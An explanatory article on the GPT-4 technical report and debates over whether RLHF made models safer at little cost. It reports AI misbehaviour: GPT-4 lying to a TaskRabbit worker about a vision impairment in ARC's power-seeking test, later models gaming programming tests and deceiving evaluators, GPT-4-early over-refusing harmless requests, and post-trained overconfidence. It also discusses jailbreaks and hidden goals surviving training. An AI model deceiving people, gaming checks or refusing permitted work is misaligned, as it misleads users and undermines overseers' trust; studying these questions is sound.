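# What the GPT-4 technical report showed about the effects of RLHF on capabilities, calibration and disallowed content

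## How GPT-4 was trained and which versions the report compared

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 along with two documents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's scores on exams and benchmarks, and the *GPT-4 System Card* covers its risks and what the company did to reduce them.

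Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a model's outputs to train it further. OpenAI reported that RLHF left GPT-4's exam scores almost unchanged, but that training after the initial stage damaged the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content, which its policies say the model should refuse to produce, 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Users could still get around the safeguards. The strength of the evidence for each finding depends on which versions of the model OpenAI compared, and the versions differ from one finding to the next.

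OpenAI kept a good deal back. Citing competition and safety, it gave no details of the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the construction of the dataset or the training method. Outsiders therefore know the general procedure, from the system card and from earlier papers, but not how much data went into each step or how long each step ran. (The PDF on the preprint server arXiv contains both documents, with the system card after the report's appendix. The web copy on ar5iv omits the system card, and with it most of the account of the safety training.)

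### From base model to assistant

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. The first, pre-training, produced the base model. In this stage, the network learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which combined public material such as web pages with data licensed from other companies. OpenAI filtered out some erotic text and added a small amount of training data from two mathematics benchmarks. Almost none of the pre-training data is from after September 2021.

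A base model continues the text it receives, so it may not answer a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave an example from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and the model produced three more ideas for writing exercises. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 launch post that the new base model also needed careful prompting to answer a question rather than just continue the text.

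Post-training is all the training that comes after this. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the methods that Ouyang and colleagues had developed for InstructGPT, a set of models fine-tuned from GPT-3. OpenAI didn't publish the quantities for GPT-4, so the numbers that follow are for InstructGPT.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning. Paid contractors called labelers read prompts and write the answers they would want from the model, and the developer trains the base model to imitate these demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 labelers and used about 13,000 prompts, some written by the labelers and some from OpenAI's customers.

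Writing good answers is slow, and ranking them is quicker. So labelers next looked at between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and put them in order, for about 33,000 prompts. These rankings served to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. For every pair of outputs that a labeler ranked, the reward model incurs a penalty of

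$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big)$$

*x* is the prompt, *y_1* is the output the labeler preferred, *y_2* is the other one, and *r* is the reward model's score. Training minimizes the average penalty, counting each prompt equally however many outputs the labeler ranked for it. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeler would prefer one output to the other. A gap of 0 gives each output a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the target was noisy.

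In the last step the reward model stands in for the labelers. The fine-tuned model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues maximized this quantity:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

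The term with β is a penalty that grows as the model in training (π^RL) drifts from the supervised one (π^SFT). Without it, training tends to find outputs that score well on the reward model but that people don't like. The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting pre-training text well. Ouyang and colleagues trained some models with γ set to zero, which they called PPO, and others with the pre-training text mixed in, which they called PPO-ptx. Unless they say otherwise, InstructGPT refers to the PPO-ptx models.

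Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF take much less computation than pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning with the pre-training mix took 60, compared with 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3.

For GPT-4, OpenAI added several methods to this process, so post-training combined work on helpfulness, accuracy and refusals. Rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that grade an output against a written rubric, supplied an extra reward during PPO. Synthetic demonstrations showed the desired style of refusal. Labelers tried to circumvent the intended behavior and ranked the resulting outputs. To reduce fabricated answers, OpenAI collected ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as false. It also had GPT-4 find and rewrite errors in its own outputs to produce more comparison pairs for the reward model.

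### The versions and the comparisons

OpenAI said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, evidently meaning pre-training, since post-training went on for months. That month it began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behavior. It spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the public launch, and ran an internal adversarial test of the release version on 10 March 2023, four days before that launch.

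The published results come from several versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice exam questions on a snapshot from 1 March 2023 and the free-response questions on a non-final snapshot from 23 February. For a biology olympiad exam, it used a snapshot from 16 December 2022. The well-known exam results, including the bar exam score in the top 10% of test takers, come from the post-trained model, while the well-known benchmark results, such as 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, come from the base model.

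The system card uses two other names. GPT-4-early is a version that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, with minimal safety work, and GPT-4-launch is the version it released. OpenAI said it left the base model out of this part of the work because the outside experts could not easily get it to show the behavior they were looking for.

The main findings therefore rest on three different kinds of comparison.

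| Finding | Versions compared | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam scores | Base model and post-trained model | All of post-training |
| Calibration on part of MMLU | Base model and post-trained model | All of post-training |
| Rates of response to disallowed and sensitive requests | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-launch | A new base model and new post-training |
| Sample answers to harmful prompts | GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch | Safety work done during post-training |

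(A sensitive request, such as one for medical advice, is one the model may answer, but only in a prescribed way.)

None of the report's comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI did not publish scores for GPT-4 after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. The exam scores in the "RLHF model" column come from a network that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, PPO and any other post-training done by that date. OpenAI's terminology makes the missing comparison somewhat hard to notice. In the system card, OpenAI used "RLHF" for the whole sequence, including demonstrations. In the technical report, it attributed the exam result to RLHF and the calibration result to "post-training", although both rest on the same kind of before-and-after comparison.

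The comparison with GPT-3.5 is an even weaker test of RLHF, because the GPT-3.5 models had also been through RLHF. According to the launch post, OpenAI applied the same process to both generations. A lower rate of bad responses in GPT-4 could come from better safety data, from the rule-based rewards, or from a more capable base model that learns a given rule more reliably, and the published rates are not enough to tell which.

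Comparing GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch is a cleaner way to judge the safety work, because both presumably came from the same base model. But GPT-4-early was already a fine-tuned assistant, and it tended to over-refuse, meaning that it turned down or hedged on harmless requests. The evidence also consists of individual answers that OpenAI acknowledged cherry-picking to illustrate particular risks. They show that the model's behavior changed on those prompts, but not how often it changes on others.

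### The alignment tax before GPT-4

The exam comparison attracted attention because people were already worried about an alignment tax before GPT-4. An alignment tax is whatever a developer loses, in capability or in cost, by making a model behave as intended. A negative tax is a net gain. Ouyang and colleagues explained that a technique with a high tax may never be adopted, because people have a reason to use a different model if the well-behaved one is noticeably worse at useful tasks.

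Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, but reinforcement learning had lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. The InstructGPT tests measured each training stage separately, so they show the effect of each stage, which the GPT-4 figures do not. The scores below are for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), with a few worked examples in each prompt.

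| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic, F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

The model trained with plain PPO did much worse than GPT-3 on all three tests, and mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. In experiments on a smaller model, the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained even when they raised that penalty to 100 times its usual value.

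The losses should not all be attributed to reinforcement learning, though. Without worked examples in the prompts, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the supervised model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08, so most of the gap was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The columns are also not strictly successive stages of one model. The supervised models in the table trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, whereas the PPO models started from a separate version that had made only two passes and had some pre-training text mixed in. Even so, these figures come much closer to showing how much each step lowered performance than anything OpenAI released about GPT-4.

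At about the same time, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reached a more favorable conclusion. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then tested full RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters. On whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, its answer was an "almost-categorical no". Small models did much worse after RLHF across a wide range of evaluations, losses the paper called severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples and about the same when it did. RLHF also made small models worse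 at programming and large ones better, although the feedback data contained almost no code.

According to a footnote, Anthropic had collected its human feedback on conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited the large models better than the small ones, and this may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

If the InstructGPT results are right, size also cannot be the whole explanation, because the model that lost 18 points on SQuADv2 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The two teams also got different results on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning by asking for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Without worked examples, OpenAI's largest model fell from 78.1% to 74.3% after plain PPO, while Bai and colleagues reported gains for both of their larger models. Anthropic had skipped the supervised stage on human demonstrations,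 gathered different feedback and trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so comparing the two papers could not show what caused the difference.

By early 2023, the usual view was therefore that an alignment tax existed, but that developers could avoid most of it with a large model or the right training mix. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4 fits this view. OpenAI wrote that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it", a qualification missing from the technical report's discussion of the exam scores. The post does not explain what the effort was. Mixing in pre-training text, as in InstructGPT, is an obvious candidate, but the system card's description of GPT-4's post-training does not include it.

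## The view that post-training made GPT-4 safer at little or no cost

Some readers took OpenAI's results as good news for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Their argument has four premises, drawn from statements that OpenAI and its staff made around the time of the launch.

1. GPT-4's abilities came mostly from pre-training, and its average exam score barely changed after RLHF.
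2. The released model responded to requests for disallowed content far less often than GPT-3.5 did.
3. Users preferred its answers.
4. In a competitive market, customers move to the model whose answers they prefer.

If all four hold, a company that aligns its models gives up little and gains customers, so it has a commercial reason to keep doing it. Some people who accept this argument go on to infer that alignment makes models more capable, or that much more powerful systems will also be easy to control. Those further claims need separate evidence.

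### What OpenAI and Sam Altman said at launch

OpenAI wrote in the launch post that its alignment work on GPT-4 had produced its best results so far, "though far from perfect", on factuality, steerability (how well users can direct the model's style and task) and staying within guardrails. OpenAI's product page advertised "safer and more useful responses", implying that safety and usefulness naturally go together.

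The evidence that users preferred GPT-4 comes from a blind comparison. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API and sampled one answer from each model. Labelers judged which answer the user would have wanted, and they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI reported in the system card that the figure against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 61.1%.

However, OpenAI removed every prompt with disallowed or sensitive content before the comparison. The second and third premises therefore rest on different sets of prompts, and the preference figures can't show whether users liked how GPT-4 refused requests. The figures also don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because both models were trained with it.

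One comparison in the technical report of GPT-4 before and after post-training supports this view. The TruthfulQA test pairs questions with false but tempting answers, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, while the model after RLHF did much better. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had not checked the post-training data for TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain could reflect exposure to the test. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own factuality tests, but that gain could come from either pre-training or post-training.

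Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader claim in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published on 25 March 2023: progress in alignment usually brings progress in capability, and vice versa, though with important exceptions. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said the two are "very close", although people outside the field tend to treat them as independent. He said that a base model can pass tests but is hard to use, and that RLHF makes it useful with remarkably little data. He added that RLHF was perhaps "not even mostly" an alignment technique, because it produces a better and more usable system. He also said that RLHF worked at the current scale, but that nobody had yet found a way to align a "super powerful system".

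Altman's point supports the conclusion that companies will use RLHF but weakens the conclusion that they will make sacrifices for safety. If RLHF is mainly a way of making a product usable, a company indifferent to safety would adopt it too. Its commercial success is then weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a safety measure that users don't notice or don't like.

### Performance, development and deployment taxes

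Jan Leike, who co-led alignment work on GPT-4, had written about these incentives before the model came out, in a post titled *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The post defines a performance tax as the performance lost compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to labelers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

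Benchmark scores are the usual measure of the performance tax, but Leike preferred to convert the loss into computation. If an aligned model needs *T*% more computation when answering to get back to the baseline's performance on some capability, the tax on that capability is *T*%. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one pays 100%. By the same reckoning, a model that has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks pays 30%, because three of the four are extra. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts all four.)

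OpenAI's exam comparison addresses only the performance tax, and only for the kinds of question on those exams. The other two taxes were not zero for GPT-4. Some of the seven months between pre-training and launch went to work that a careful company might do anyway, but a company in a hurry could have sold access much sooner. Leike pointed out that each day of delay costs money if customers would pay for the unaligned model. He wrote that the work on GPT-3 had taken about nine months, but that OpenAI could by then produce a "pretty good" model within three because it could reuse data and code.

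OpenAI never published a development cost for GPT-4's post-training. For InstructGPT, Leike's rough guess was 5% to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. That share is much larger than for computing alone because it includes building the software, managing labelers and paying researchers. Most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so its share should shrink as models become more expensive to pre-train.

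Leike was less confident about the market than the four-premise argument suggests. He agreed that RLHF had made language models far more usable, and he called this a significantly negative performance tax for most purposes. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred, on average, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. But he noted that this comparison left out content restrictions, and that refusing legitimate requests is a performance tax on those requests.

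He also thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch providers. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike acknowledged that the products differed in other respects and that this was only a correlation. Still, the example shows how commercial incentives that favor alignment when it makes a model do what customers ask can work against it when it makes the model decline.

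### The case for a negative tax

In 2024 some alignment researchers argued that the alignment tax on leading models was negative, meaning that aligning the models had made them more useful. They said the released version of GPT-4 was both far more useful and far better aligned than its base model. They added that the leading companies had all adopted RLHF, probably because they could not compete without it rather than because they feared a catastrophe. They hoped to find more techniques that even a developer with no interest in safety would have to use.

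Outside evaluators' tests of GPT-4 agents, which are programs that let the model act repeatedly, for example by running commands on a computer, give this view some support. The evaluators gave the agents 195 tasks, including fixing faulty servers, building simple web services and answering hard science questions. With the same simple program, the base model succeeded about 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 release about 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the evaluators' most elaborate agent produced a gain of about the same size. However, the evaluators had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and better prompts would probably have narrowed the gap.

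But the evaluators were measuring how much post-training might add to a model's *dangerous* capabilities. A rise from 5% to 30% is a negative alignment tax if the tasks are useful but an added risk if they are harmful, and largely the same training produces either result.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what one counts as alignment. Post-training taught GPT-4 to answer questions and follow instructions, which made it more useful but also more dangerous in the hands of someone with bad intentions. It also taught GPT-4 to refuse some requests, which made it safer and slightly less useful. The gain in usefulness is much larger than the loss, so post-training can make the model more useful overall even if teaching it to refuse makes it less useful. Measuring that loss would require comparing GPT-4 with a version trained only to be helpful, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

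A second difficulty is that even if today's alignment techniques have a negative tax and improve products every year, a safe version of some future advanced system could still be much harder to build than an unsafe one.

The proponents accepted much of this. They called RLHF imperfect, expected it not to scale to much more powerful systems, and said that trade-offs between performance and alignment would remain. They claimed that some techniques improve the trade-off, not that anyone had solved alignment. When a critic replied that RLHF makes alignment worse by hiding failures, they answered that this seemed false for current models.

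### What people expected in 2019

Another argument compares GPT-4 with earlier fears about AI. A typical example from around 2019 was a household robot that breaks a vase while cleaning because its designers rewarded it for a clean room and didn't account for the vase. People have so many preferences like this that writing them all down seemed hopeless.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, often said it would be hard to obtain a usable specification of what people value. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a longtime participant in these debates, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 had weakened this worry, because it was already fairly good at extracting preferences from human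 data.

A related argument is that ordinary RLHF with careful supervisors was roughly enough to get GPT-4 to do what people meant and not merely what they literally asked, avoid serious side effects, and handle unexpected ethical dilemmas sensibly. In 2019 it was plausible that this would require elaborate new training methods. RLHF may still fail for systems far beyond human ability, but if it fails only above the human level, developers could build aligned systems of about human ability and use them to help align the next ones.

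How surprising GPT-4's behavior was depends on what one expected. By 2017, some alignment researchers already expected RLHF to work well on language models. They worried about systems whose proposals are too complicated for people to evaluate, and about systems that behave well only until they can get away with something else. They never expected an AI to cause a catastrophe because it didn't understand that people would object. People with this view expect RLHF to break down in capable agents that understand their own situation, and they don't expect a badly behaved chatbot to be the first sign. They would have predicted GPT-4's good everyday behavior, so for them it is weak evidence either way about whether RLHF will break down. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that AI systems would struggle to understand what people want.

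### Belrose and Pope on future systems

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope drew the most ambitious conclusion in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, summarized them as putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that people will probably keep control of AI, and that even if AI becomes too fast for direct supervision, instilling human values in it will be easy.

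In their essay, Belrose and Pope base their case partly on the claim that AI systems are "white boxes". Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and training adjusts those numbers directly, but nobody can do this to a human brain. A person can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, whereas Belrose and Pope thought training would tend to overwrite such a desire in an AI. Belrose has said the argument doesn't depend on future systems resembling language models, as long as developers train them in this direct way. Belrose and Pope also reject jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control.

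Critics questioned whether access gives control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that having the numbers is a reason for hope, but finds a "huge gap" between having them and understanding what they do, and says research on understanding them is moving slowly. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that RLHF produces systems whose outputs graders prefer, which are not necessarily the systems graders would prefer. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 does not settle this disagreement, because it measures outputs, which both sides agree RLHF can improve.

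### Later revisions

Leike, who had since moved to Anthropic, returned to the subject in 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He remained optimistic, and the subtitle says that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". But reinforcement learning had become a much larger part of training than it was for GPT-4, and he listed worrying signs in the first models trained heavily with it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed the tests on programming tasks, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he said, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved." In the same article, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

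There is no sign that Barnett, Belrose or Pope have withdrawn their arguments. Some people who reject the ambitious part of the optimistic view have also come to support its modest part, that current models mostly behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues, an Anthropic researcher calls most current language models "pretty well aligned".

In the 2023 interview, Altman said he wanted OpenAI's "degree of alignment" to increase faster than its models' capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges the industry by a similar standard and argues that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

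## The view that post-training changed surface behaviour and had hidden costs

Other readers saw the same results as bad news, or as no news at all. They raised three objections, which people often ran together:

- Training a model to refuse hides its dangerous abilities without removing them. Unchanged exam scores are therefore what one should expect, and they are no comfort.
- The loss of calibration is itself a failure of alignment, because an honest system should report how uncertain it is. Standard benchmarks don't count this loss.
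- Good behavior in a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about systems that can deceive people or act on long-term plans.

These claims don't depend on one another. A reader could be satisfied with GPT-4's refusals and still object to the lost calibration, and different evidence would count against each claim.

### Refusals and hidden abilities

A model learns chemistry, programming and persuasion in pre-training, and some of what it learns is dangerous. Safety training then rewards it for declining certain requests, but not for losing the knowledge behind them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison still has to answer chemistry questions on an exam. If this view is right, the similar average exam scores before and after RLHF suggest that the dangerous knowledge survived along with the rest. OpenAI accepted the main premise, writing in the system card that the base model's potential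 to generate harmful content remains latent after fine-tuning.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #4*, a newsletter on the week of the release, repeated a popular image in which pre-training produces an alien monster and RLHF puts a mask on it. He expected jailbreaks to persist unless someone discovered something unexpected, and concluded that the strategy "will never make the model actually safe in any meaningful sense". A commenter on *GPT-4 Plugs In*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's alignment work "a thin veneer, done after training".

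Nathan Labenz, who spent two months testing GPT-4 before its release, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that alignment "does not happen by default" and that models trained with naive RLHF are dangerous. If raters reward only helpfulness, a model learns to help with harmful requests too, and developers have to add something later to make it refuse.

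Some later measurements fit the argument. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended open models' weights from before and after post-training in different proportions. Blends closer to the base model produced more toxic outputs but scored about the same on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Post-training had therefore changed these models' behaviour without much changing their knowledge.

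The argument would be seriously weakened if post-training lowered scores on tests like WMDP but not on ordinary exams, or if determined attackers could no longer extract the withheld material. Vojta Kovarik, who took the pessimists' side in the debate over Barnett's post, said he would revise his view if developers could make language models that were impossible to jailbreak even with no filters on the input or output.

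Optimists can accept most of this and still judge models by their behaviour, just as people judge chemists by their conduct even though chemists know how to make poisons. A jailbroken model does what its user wants against its developer's wishes, which is different from pursuing aims of its own. When a critic said that RLHF covers up failures, the researchers who argued in 2024 for a negative alignment tax replied that without such training, leading models would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked, and that by default they don't.

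The critic replied that RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, so any score based on such actions will improve almost by definition. He preferred to ask how RLHF affects society. For example, he said developers can use it to train a model that removes spambots or one that writes more persuasive spam, and that the second is easier. This is a good reason not to treat a falling rate of bad answers as a measure of the whole problem, but it doesn't show that the fall is worthless to the people who would otherwise have received those answers or been harmed by them.

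### Calibration as part of alignment

In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter called the lost calibration "a bad sign for alignment in general", arguing that alignment should preserve calibration or improve it. The reasoning is that users need to know when to check a model's answers. If the model sounds equally sure of an answer that is 60% likely to be right and one that is 95% likely, users can't tell which one needs checking, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. Another commenter suspected that RLHF had trained the model to exaggerate its confidence because raters reward the appearance of helpfulness.

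Mowshowitz also thought the finding mattered in practice. He imagined an interface that colored each claim by the model's confidence, and suggested letting the post-trained model propose answers while the base model estimated how likely each one was to be correct. He also noticed that the post-trained model's errors resembled the way people lump probabilities into rough categories such as "highly unlikely" and "50/50". He reasoned that if RLHF had copied one human bias, it had probably copied others, and predicted that tests would find more scope insensitivity (caring about a problem without regard to its size), more of the sunk cost fallacy, and more cases of a story seeming more likely because of extra detail.

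That prediction gives this objection an unusually clear test. Researchers could run the standard experiments on a model before and after RLHF, and if the other biases had not grown, the calibration loss would look like an isolated quirk. Mowshowitz went beyond the evidence, though, when he wrote that RLHF was "deliberately" upsetting calibration. OpenAI reported the loss as an effect of post-training and did not say it was intended.

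The claim that ordinary benchmarks miss the problem has held up well. Hu and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, to compare the expected calibration error (ECE) of seven open models with that of their post-trained versions. ECE is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
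|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Post-training changed the models' accuracy very little, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised their average confidence from around 40% to over 90%. Hu and colleagues therefore count lost calibration as part of the alignment tax. They also found that post-training made outputs less varied, another loss that exam scores don't measure. In 2023, Mowshowitz passed on a user's complaint, based on impression rather than measurement, that "splash damage" from GPT-4's restrictions made it essentially useless for creative work.

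Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RLHF, disputed whether the result was a failure of honesty. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes A 80% likely to be the answer and B 20%. A base model imitates text, so it gives A a probability of about 80%. A helpful assistant should say A every time, or better, "probably A". The probability that it will *say* A is then close to 100%, and no longer measures how likely A is to be true. He expected the two models to do about equally badly if asked to state their confidence in words.

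Another participant replied that only factual accuracy should matter for a yes-or-no question, so a good training objective could keep the two probabilities matched. Christiano agreed that the learned reward probably doesn't give a model the right incentive to quantify its uncertainty. His defense works only if users can recover the lost information some other way. If a post-trained model's stated confidence were as reliable as the base model's probabilities, that would answer most of the objection. The objection would be stronger if the model were also overconfident in words.

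Calibration also depends on the questions. Any system that is not omniscient would look badly overconfident on a test made up entirely of false statements that it considers more than 50% likely. The finding that the base model was well calibrated therefore applies to the questions that OpenAI used, and the objection holds only if the loss of calibration also appears on other questions, as it did for Hu and colleagues' models.

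### Systems that can deceive or plan

The third objection is that a system of GPT-4's ability would be expected to behave well whether or not its training had given it good aims. People who make this objection usually agree that GPT-4 did behave well. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked in 2023 that current systems were not yet dangerous, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, replied that nobody was saying they were.

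Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a 95% chance of behaving well if RLHF instills the right aims, and a 90% chance if RLHF only teaches it what raters approve of. Seeing good behaviour then multiplies the odds in favour of the right aims by only 95/90, or about 1.06. The two possibilities lead to clearly different behaviour only when a system can find actions that look good to raters but aren't, or can tell when nobody is checking.

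The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, prompted GPT-4 with the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, then worked through tasks such as renting a server. It found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. In one task, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. Told to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 could evidently produce a lie that served a plan, but ARC had supplied the goal, so the episode is little evidence of whether the model would deceive anyone unprompted. Mowshowitz complained that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model or test the final version, so GPT-4's failure at the larger task is limited evidence of what it could do.

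This objection would weaken if systems kept behaving well once they could make plans too complicated for people to supervise. That test comes late, so optimists look at the trend. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post argued that deep learning usually lets researchers test a method on small models and then on a smooth range of larger ones, so a method would fail suddenly only if large systems needed fundamentally different techniques. Pope had argued similarly in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that successful advances in capability tend to fit with existing alignment methods, and he expected RLHF to carry over to new architectures.

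Pessimists don't think the trend shows much about superhuman systems. One of them wrote that he had predicted that systems below human ability could oversee one another without catastrophe, so seeing it happen told him little about whether such systems could oversee superhuman ones. He also doubted the plan to use AI of about human ability to align its successors, because he thought a system able to do that much difficult work quickly would already be superhuman. The deception and test-gaming that Leike listed in 2026 somewhat support the pessimists, since they appeared as models became more capable. But researchers noticed them, which one wouldn't expect from a system that behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving.

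### Barnett's exchange with MIRI

The longest argument over what GPT-4 implied took place under Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett said MIRI had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that rates how good any outcome is and to make an AI care about following its instructions. He said GPT-4 had made the first problem look easier, and that a developer could soon ask a similar model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He insisted that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AI would fail to understand human values.

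Yudkowsky replied that he had never "since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outputs a person would approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. He compared progress on the first to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but don't address the main difficulty. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned.

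Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that preferences should be harder to instill than accurate beliefs. He said reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because an error in reasoning about one subject tends to cause errors in others, but an AI with bad values can be just as good at astrophysics. The commenter 1a3orn objected that training can bite back too, since developers can penalize bad conduct as readily as false statements, and in finer detail as the model improves. Bensinger replied that penalties act only on behavior. Suppose developers want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, but it actually wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds will help. Training would not correct this goal, because the AI would still behave as the developers intended.

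Some of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't have them. One pointed out that in RLHF the reward model starts out as a copy of a pre-trained language model, so what the language model has learned about people feeds directly into the training signal. This question is a serious difficulty for the pessimists, because if no behavior could show that a model cares about something, the claim that it doesn't care isn't based on evidence either. Kovarik offered a version of the pessimists' view that is easier to test. He was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but thought the problem was making powerful systems care *robustly*, that is, without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations, and under much more pressure to achieve a goal.

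Soares discounted GPT-4's moral competence for a different reason. He wrote that the hard part was always identifying goals that stay good when a very powerful system pursues them, not knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. Ordinary people can't identify such goals directly either, he said. Barnett asked him to name something humans could do that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to arrive at an idea like having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He added that this would only loosely test the ability he cared about.

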